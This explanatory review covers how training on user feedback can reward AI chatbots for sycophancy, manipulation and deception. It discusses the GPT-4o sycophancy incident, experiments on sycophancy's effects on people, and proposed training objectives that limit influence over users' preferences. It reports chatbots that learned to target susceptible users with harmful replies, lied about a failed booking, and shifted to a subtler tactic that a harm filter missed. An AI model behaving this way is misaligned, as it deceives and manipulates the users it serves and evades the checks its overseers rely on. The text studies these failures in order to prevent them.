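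A simplified example shows why a small minority of users is enough for training to reward harmful replies. Suppose susceptible users account for 2% of conversations and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A chatbot that always gives good replies gets approval in 98% of conversations, and one that always gives harmful replies gets it in 2%. A chatbot that can recognise the two groups and give each the replies it prefers gets approval in every conversation. The majority's ratings don't discourage harmful replies to susceptible users, because those ratings concern different prompts.

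The team tried two main safeguards. Mixing conventional safety data into training had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped lying about a failed booking but learned instead to question whether the user should travel at all, which the filter detected less easily.

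Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they matched the starting model's scores when 2% of users were susceptible. Safety data sometimes improved the scores without reducing the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A benchmark that averages over ordinary prompts is unlikely to include the few cues that trigger the behaviour.

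These experiments clearly show what behaviors training can find when the feedback rewards them. They provide more limited evidence about changing people, and that evidence varies with the setting. The political users already held their views and the therapy users already wanted to continue their habits, so the chatbot earned its ratings by going along with them. When the chatbot lied about the booking, it created a false belief. Discouraging the trip comes closest to what happened to Alice, because a user who no longer wants to travel has no reason to complain about the failed booking. In the advice setting, the chatbot affected what undecided users chose to do, and the good experience that followed raised their later ratings.

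But the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users respond in these ways, and a simulated user's stated change of mind is not evidence that a person would have changed theirs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies. This is a fair defence of the findings on targeting, since some people do reward validation of bad decisions. It doesn't establish how common such people are, or whether a model could identify them from real conversations as reliably as from backgrounds written for the purpose.

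A model's ability to target individual evaluators also depends on who gives the feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. When a user rates the reply, the user's own messages contain clues about them. Williams and colleagues note that annotators are an exception when they hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did for HH-RLHF. That dataset is therefore closer to user feedback than its description as annotator data suggests.

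### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

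The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI explained that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. The update's other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

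Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. In a trial with a small share of users, ratings and usage patterns suggested that people liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Choosing between finished models by user approval can reward sycophancy even if the training signal doesn't include user approval. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike gave a similar warning about selecting recommenders by user retention.

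OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company was revising its methods to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to introduce an optional early testing phase and to give hands-on testing more weight when it conflicts with quantitative results. The company stated these intentions within days of the incident.

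The case shows that pressure towards agreement can affect a widely used product and get past a commercial review. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The posts also don't show that the update changed its users. Users could have rated the new model higher because they already liked agreement, and most of them used it for only a few days.

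### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, to test whether a sycophantic model changes the people who use it. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studies what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image instead of a factual claim.

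The researchers first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 deployed models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The community had judged the writer to be wrong in every one of these posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. Community votes don't establish who was morally right, but they show how often the models' verdicts differed from other people's.

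In the first experiment, 804 people read an account of a dispute and then an AI response that either supported the writer or agreed with the community that the writer was wrong. They answered from the writer's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team had modified one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic, to about the same degree as commercial models, and another not to be. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 7:

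| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | Hypothetical dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference in willingness to make amends.

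The second experiment is the most direct evidence that conversation with a model can change its evaluator's beliefs and intentions. The team randomly assigned real participants, who judged their own behaviour. Their beliefs about who was right and their intentions are both part of the cognitive state as Carroll and colleagues define it. It is less clear whether their preferences changed. Someone who comes to believe the quarrel was the other person's fault may want fair treatment as much as before, and see less to apologise for.

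The comparison also doesn't show which chatbot influenced people. Everyone talked to one of two chatbots, so the gap of about one point could come from the sycophantic one raising people's confidence, the other persuading them that they were more at fault than they had thought, or both. Under the definition of influence that uses inaction as the baseline, separating these effects would require a third group that thought about the conflict without any AI, or asking the same questions before the conversation as well as after it.

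The experiment also didn't train either chatbot on these participants' feedback. It shows that sycophantic behaviour gets better ratings and changes people, but not that the change caused the better ratings. Participants may have enjoyed the agreement from the first reply. If so, training on their ratings would still reward the behaviour, and the change in their judgement would be a side effect. A developer trying to remove the effect would need to know which explanation is right, because if people reward agreement itself, having them judge before the conversation has affected them won't remove the problem.

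Cheng and colleagues describe how the effects could nevertheless compound. People return to the sycophantic model because they trust it, their positive feedback makes later models more sycophantic, and developers have little commercial reason to intervene. The experiment's only evidence for the first step is what participants said they intended to do, immediately after the conversation. The team didn't observe whether they returned or test whether their new view of the conflict lasted. The earlier finding that people's judgements shift with wording and context is a reason to expect some of the effect to fade.

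### Which objectives the findings bear on

The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update applied to individual replies, as did the ratings in Williams and colleagues' therapy and political settings. These cases are closest to myopic reward because a user judges each reply just after reading it. They confirm that a short horizon doesn't prevent sycophancy or the encouragement of harmful habits.

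The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also judged complete answers after reading them, which fits final reward if each token counts as a step. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment fits final reward if each turn counts as a step. People rated the chatbot after eight rounds, and by then the two groups differed in how they saw their own conduct. Training on those ratings would favour the sycophantic version, which had affected the views of the people who rated it.

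There is the least evidence about real-time reward. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, an early reply could earn reward from a user's later ratings, but only over two turns and with simulated users. The team also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem that real-time reward favours influence over a long enough horizon. None of these studies trained a model over long conversations using a person's earlier judgement as the reward, so they don't test the prediction that initial reward leads to lock-in.

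OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction could reduce sycophancy if people come to regret acting on flattering advice, just as clickbait eventually disappoints readers. But Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so a measure based on return visits might reward sycophancy. They stated this preference before they had acted on the advice. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to ask them again some weeks later, once they knew how the conflict had turned out.

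## Training objectives that allow for change

A fixed reward function can lock people into their past preferences, while one that follows their current judgement can reward the AI for changing that judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives meant to avoid both problems by considering how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Other researchers keep the objective and change the labels, for instance by showing evaluators a response's consequences or by giving recent judgements more weight.

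### Judging by who the person would have been

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the cognitive state the person would have been in at that step without the AI. That state is often uncertain, so the objective averages over the possibilities. The policy maximises the expected value of

Σ over steps t, Σ over states θ of P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × R(t, θ)

Suppose that without an assistant, Alice would have a 30% chance of giving up her diet by March. The score for refusing her order in March is then a weighted average of two judgements, with 70% of the weight on that of an Alice who still wants the diet and 30% on that of an Alice who doesn't. The assistant can't change these weights by soothing her, because they are based on a hypothetical history in which it did nothing.

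Natural shifts reward weakens lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a three-step interaction begins. Under initial reward, the best policy influences him at every step and scores 300. Without the AI, he would return to his natural outlook after one step, so natural shifts reward uses his conspiracy-theorist reward function for the first step and his natural one for the other two. The best policy then shows him one conspiracy theory and stops, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. At the second step, the real Bob is still a conspiracy theorist and would score inaction at −100, but the objective ignores that score.

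Ignoring the real person's preferences can also do harm. Derek, the would-be poet, would never take up poetry without encouragement, so the objective scores every step by the preferences of his ambitious self. The best policy therefore makes him a poet and disregards his unhappiness. Similarly, readers who see only ordinary news keep trusting their feed, and in the earlier example trusting readers score clickbait 8 and ordinary news 5. The policy therefore shows clickbait at every step, even after the real readers have stopped trusting the feed. The objective also can't account for improvements in preferences that wouldn't have happened naturally. If a pupil would have gone on disliking algebra without a tutor, the objective scores every lesson by the preferences of a pupil who dislikes algebra.

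### A test with simulated recommendations

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a related objective in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their recommender maximised the sum of three equally weighted scores, which valued the items a user chose by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Natural preferences would ideally be those that users would develop if they could see and process all the available content. The team approximated them with the preferences that users develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They describe the mixture as a way of hedging between imperfect definitions of value.

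Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the team trained a model on ten-step histories from 7,500 simulated users. The model inferred preferences that would explain the users' choices and predicted how a new recommender would change those preferences. This required the team to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

The simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender a reason to push them there. With full access to the users' true preferences, the team obtained these scores:

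| Training objective | Horizon | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | One step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only | Long | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three scores | One step | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| All three scores | Long | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement satisfied the preferences it had produced, but its recommendations had negative value under users' natural preferences. Training on all three scores largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. That is a substantial loss for a company that earns money from engagement, although the paper calls it slight.

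The higher sum is partly expected, because the recommender was trained to maximise it. In a harder test, where the designer has to estimate preferences, the team trained recommenders on interactions simulated by the learned model and then scored them by the users' true preferences. The recommender trained on all three scores reached 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one trained on engagement alone. The learned model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the worse one's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value.

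Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change in more complicated ways, and that they chose a setting in which manipulation would increase reward. The random recommender isn't neutral either. Its users' preferences drifted in the opposite direction from those of the engagement-trained recommenders' users. Calling that drift natural means choosing one kind of exposure as the standard for judging the others.

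### Removing the gain from changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a designer who wrote a reward for them would have to rank political views. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs.

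Their path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action, while the rest of the world responds to what the system actually does. This goes further than natural shifts reward, which replaces only the standard used to judge the outcome. In the earlier example of the man who drinks too little water, making him anxious about dehydration scores well under natural shifts reward, because he really does drink more and that is better by his original standard. Under the path-specific objective, his target stays at two units, so the predicted amount he drinks stays at one and frightening him adds no reward.

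The system can still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues are less optimistic, and read Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender as evidence that many real settings are unstable.

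The objective also requires a causal model of the person, because the designer has to separate the effects of an action that pass through the person's beliefs from those that don't. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify this split for effects beyond a single step.

### Forbidding influence altogether

Constrained real-time reward adds up the scores people give each step as they experience it, but allows only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of cognitive states the same as it would be under inaction. Alice's 30% chance of giving up her diet must stay at 30%, so the assistant can't soothe her into giving it up. It also can't encourage her to keep to it, which is the help she asked for in January.

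This constraint rules out both deliberate and accidental influence, relative to the chosen baseline, but it also rules out most useful behaviour. Cognitive states include beliefs, so even a correct answer to a factual question breaks the constraint if the person wouldn't otherwise have learned it. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. A designer could relax the rule to allow small changes or exempt some beliefs, but would then have to decide which changes are acceptable, a decision the constraint was meant to avoid.

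### Letting every cognitive state compare the policy with inaction

ParetoUD allows influence if no version of the person would rather the AI had done nothing. It has two conditions. The policy must be unambiguously desirable, which means that

V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ) for every reachable cognitive state θ

The policy must also be Pareto efficient among the policies that pass this test, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another.

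Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objective with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, the cook prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but all three think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. These invented scores fit those rankings:

| Who judges | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching | Do nothing |
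|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about the best policy. ParetoUD still permits encouraging either career, since every score in the first two columns is higher than the zero in its row. It doesn't rank one career above the other, because switching which one is encouraged makes one of Taylor's selves worse off.

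ParetoUD never weighs the cook's scores against the teacher's, so it doesn't need them to be on a common scale. Multiplying the teacher's row by 100 wouldn't change the result. This is an advantage when scores come from comparisons, which can't establish a common scale.

Bob's selves disagree about whether influence is better than inaction. Over three steps, natural Bob scores constant inaction at 30, and each step of influence lowers his total by 110. A policy that influences Bob even once therefore gives natural Bob at most −80 and fails the test, as does any policy with some chance of influencing him. Influenced Bob scores constant inaction at −300 and would gain 200 from each step of influence, but ParetoUD doesn't let his gains offset natural Bob's losses. He can't veto inaction either, because it is the standard of comparison, so he is left with a policy he strongly dislikes.

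The test can also become stricter as a system becomes more capable. Influence fails the test if the person would object to it in any state that some policy could produce, even if the system would never produce that state. If a more persuasive system could turn Taylor into someone who hated both careers, that possible Taylor's objection would rule out the encouragement that the other three welcome.

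The table shows the policies that Carroll and colleagues derive for four of their examples:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana | Man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Do nothing | Make him a poet | Do nothing | Frighten him into drinking more |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Frighten him into drinking more |

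The last column shows that ParetoUD isn't always cautious. It permits making the man anxious because all his possible selves prefer the result to inaction, and the scores don't separately count objections to the method. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

All three objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose Alice asks for fast food in March. If doing nothing means that the assistant ignores the request and she goes without, January Alice can veto placing the order. If it means that the assistant doesn't exist and she orders the food herself, March Alice can veto a refusal. ParetoUD therefore gives opposite answers under the two definitions, even though each Alice's preferences are the same in both cases.

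### Showing evaluators the consequences

Developers can also change what evaluators know when they rate a response. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated outcomes of a response before they rate it. If an assistant tells Alice that a burger contains little salt, she might rate the reply highly at the time, but she would probably rate it lower after seeing a simulated rise in her blood pressure.

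The paper tests the method with simulations and human participants on three tasks in which an AI system acts as a consultant. Compared with RLHF on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved users' actual outcomes while keeping their satisfaction high. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over between tasks. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of complicated, multi-stage decisions.

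Hindsight simulation should weaken the reward for deception, since false claims often look worse once their consequences are visible. It does less to address changes that people come to endorse. A simulation of the soothing assistant might show a contented Alice, and an evaluator could approve of the outcome for that reason. But the developer could also ask Alice to judge the simulated outcome in January, before anything has changed her. Hindsight simulation could therefore protect her earlier preferences or override them, depending on who judges the outcome. Because the reward depends on the simulator, training can also favour advice that works out well only in the simulation.

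### Giving recent labels more weight

Non-stationary preference optimisation addresses outdated labels. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to data in which preferences drift, by giving older comparisons less weight.

If half of Alice's labels are refusals from January and half are orders from March, ordinary fitting gives refusing and ordering the same score. If each label's weight halves every month, the January labels count a quarter as much as the March ones. The fitted probability of preferring the order is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%, which corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.39. This weighting makes the estimate less precise. However many years Alice keeps labelling at the same rate, the estimate is only about as precise as an unweighted one from three months of labels.

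In experiments with artificial data, the method outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences drifted. The researchers also tested different types and strengths of drift with Meta's language model Llama 2. They added the drift to the data themselves, so the experiments measured how well the method follows a change in preferences but didn't test what happens when the policy causes that change.

Discounting old labels tracks changes in preferences but doesn't limit the AI's part in causing them, because the weights depend only on a label's age. If Alice's doctor has told her that she no longer needs the diet, the method correctly lets her new judgement replace the old one. But it adopts her new judgement just as quickly if her assistant has reassured her into giving up the diet. With repeated training, the reward would then adjust sooner to a policy's influence on people.

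### Keeping disagreement visible and shortening the horizon

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for hidden context, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. For Alice's pooled labels, a wide range would show that some labels strongly favour one response and others strongly favour the other. A cautious developer could then train the policy to avoid responses that might score very badly. But the method can't tell whether Alice changed her mind or two annotators disagreed all along, or whether the AI contributed to the disagreement.

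Limiting the horizon acts more directly on the AI's incentive. In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the policy learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's view of how useful the step will be later. A soothing reply gets no credit for the higher ratings Alice gives next month unless the overseer foresees them and approves. This removes the reward for multi-step influence that the overseer wouldn't endorse. However, a reply can still earn reward by immediately flattering or misleading the overseer, and MONA gives up good long-term plans whose value the overseer can't recognise. It also follows changes in Alice's preferences only as far as the overseer does.

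### Why one rule can't serve both Bob and Diana

Tired Diana doesn't want her AI fitness coach to nudge her, but energised Diana does. Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's. Suppose that the coach should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then imagine a system that meets one of the two at random. Even a more sophisticated objective makes a mistake in at least one case if it uses only the scores and the transitions, because these are the same in both.

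Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead to inaction for both people, while real-time and final reward lead to influence for both. A designer could write a different rule for each person in a small example, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this is impractical on social media, where any choice of content may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and a single objective has to cover all of these.

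The argument depends on the intuition that the two cases differ. Someone who thinks the coach should respect Diana's wish to be left alone can accept that it should do nothing in both cases. But they would also have to explain why it should do nothing whenever she is tired, since she may have installed it to get her moving.

### Weighing past and future selves

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in people's decisions about their own lives. Edna Ullmann-Margalit questioned whether anyone can choose rationally when a decision will change the standards they choose by. L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard argued that such choices have no rational basis. Richard Pettigrew disagrees. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his account, a person can decide by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

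Applied to Bob, with weight w on his natural self and 1 − w on his influenced self, each step is worth:

- influence: −100w + 100(1 − w)
- inaction: 10w − 100(1 − w)

Inaction is better when w is above about 65%. The threshold is the same for Diana, but her weights can differ. If natural Bob has a weight of 80% and tired Diana has a weight of 50%, the rule is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The weights supply information that the structure lacks, so someone has to justify them.

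The result also depends on how strongly each self reports its preferences. If influenced Bob doubled both his scores, natural Bob would need a weight of about 78% to prevent the influence. Carroll and colleagues add that natural Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case the weights count that preference twice. They also note that a person who resets the weights at each decision may not keep to a plan. If Bob always gives his current self a weight of 80%, natural Bob chooses inaction, but if he ever becomes a conspiracy theorist, he chooses to remain one.

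### Approval before and after

L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge, an institution's attempt to steer people's choices, is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Diana's coach passes this test because energised Diana approves of the nudge, but the system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist also passes, because influenced Bob approves. Pettigrew objects that the test misleads when the nudge has manipulated the preferences people use to judge it. He proposes that people must agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial.

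Natural Bob's objection now blocks the influence. Tired Diana need not block the nudge, because Pettigrew distinguishes between local utilities, which reflect what someone values at a given moment, and global utilities, which also give weight to what they value at other times, and approval depends only on the global ones. Tired Diana may hate the idea of exercise and still think that her energised self's values should count. With the scores above, she approves of the nudge if she gives her energised self a weight of more than about 35%. Natural Bob can give his influenced self no weight at all, in which case he still objects.

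This is a promising way to separate the two cases, because a designer could ask people for the judgements it relies on. Alice's January request to refuse unhealthy food was a judgement of this kind, about how much her later cravings should count. The answers are useful only if the system has not yet influenced the people giving them, and an assistant that benefits from generous weights has an incentive to encourage people to choose such weights.

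Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps. The extension matters because a series of acceptable nudges can add up to an unacceptable change. An assistant might relax Alice's diet slightly each week, with her approval both before and after each change. By the end of the year, she could be eating in a way she would have rejected outright in January. Requiring every reachable version of Alice to approve the whole policy would prevent this, but it would also let January Alice veto changes that she would later have good reasons to want.
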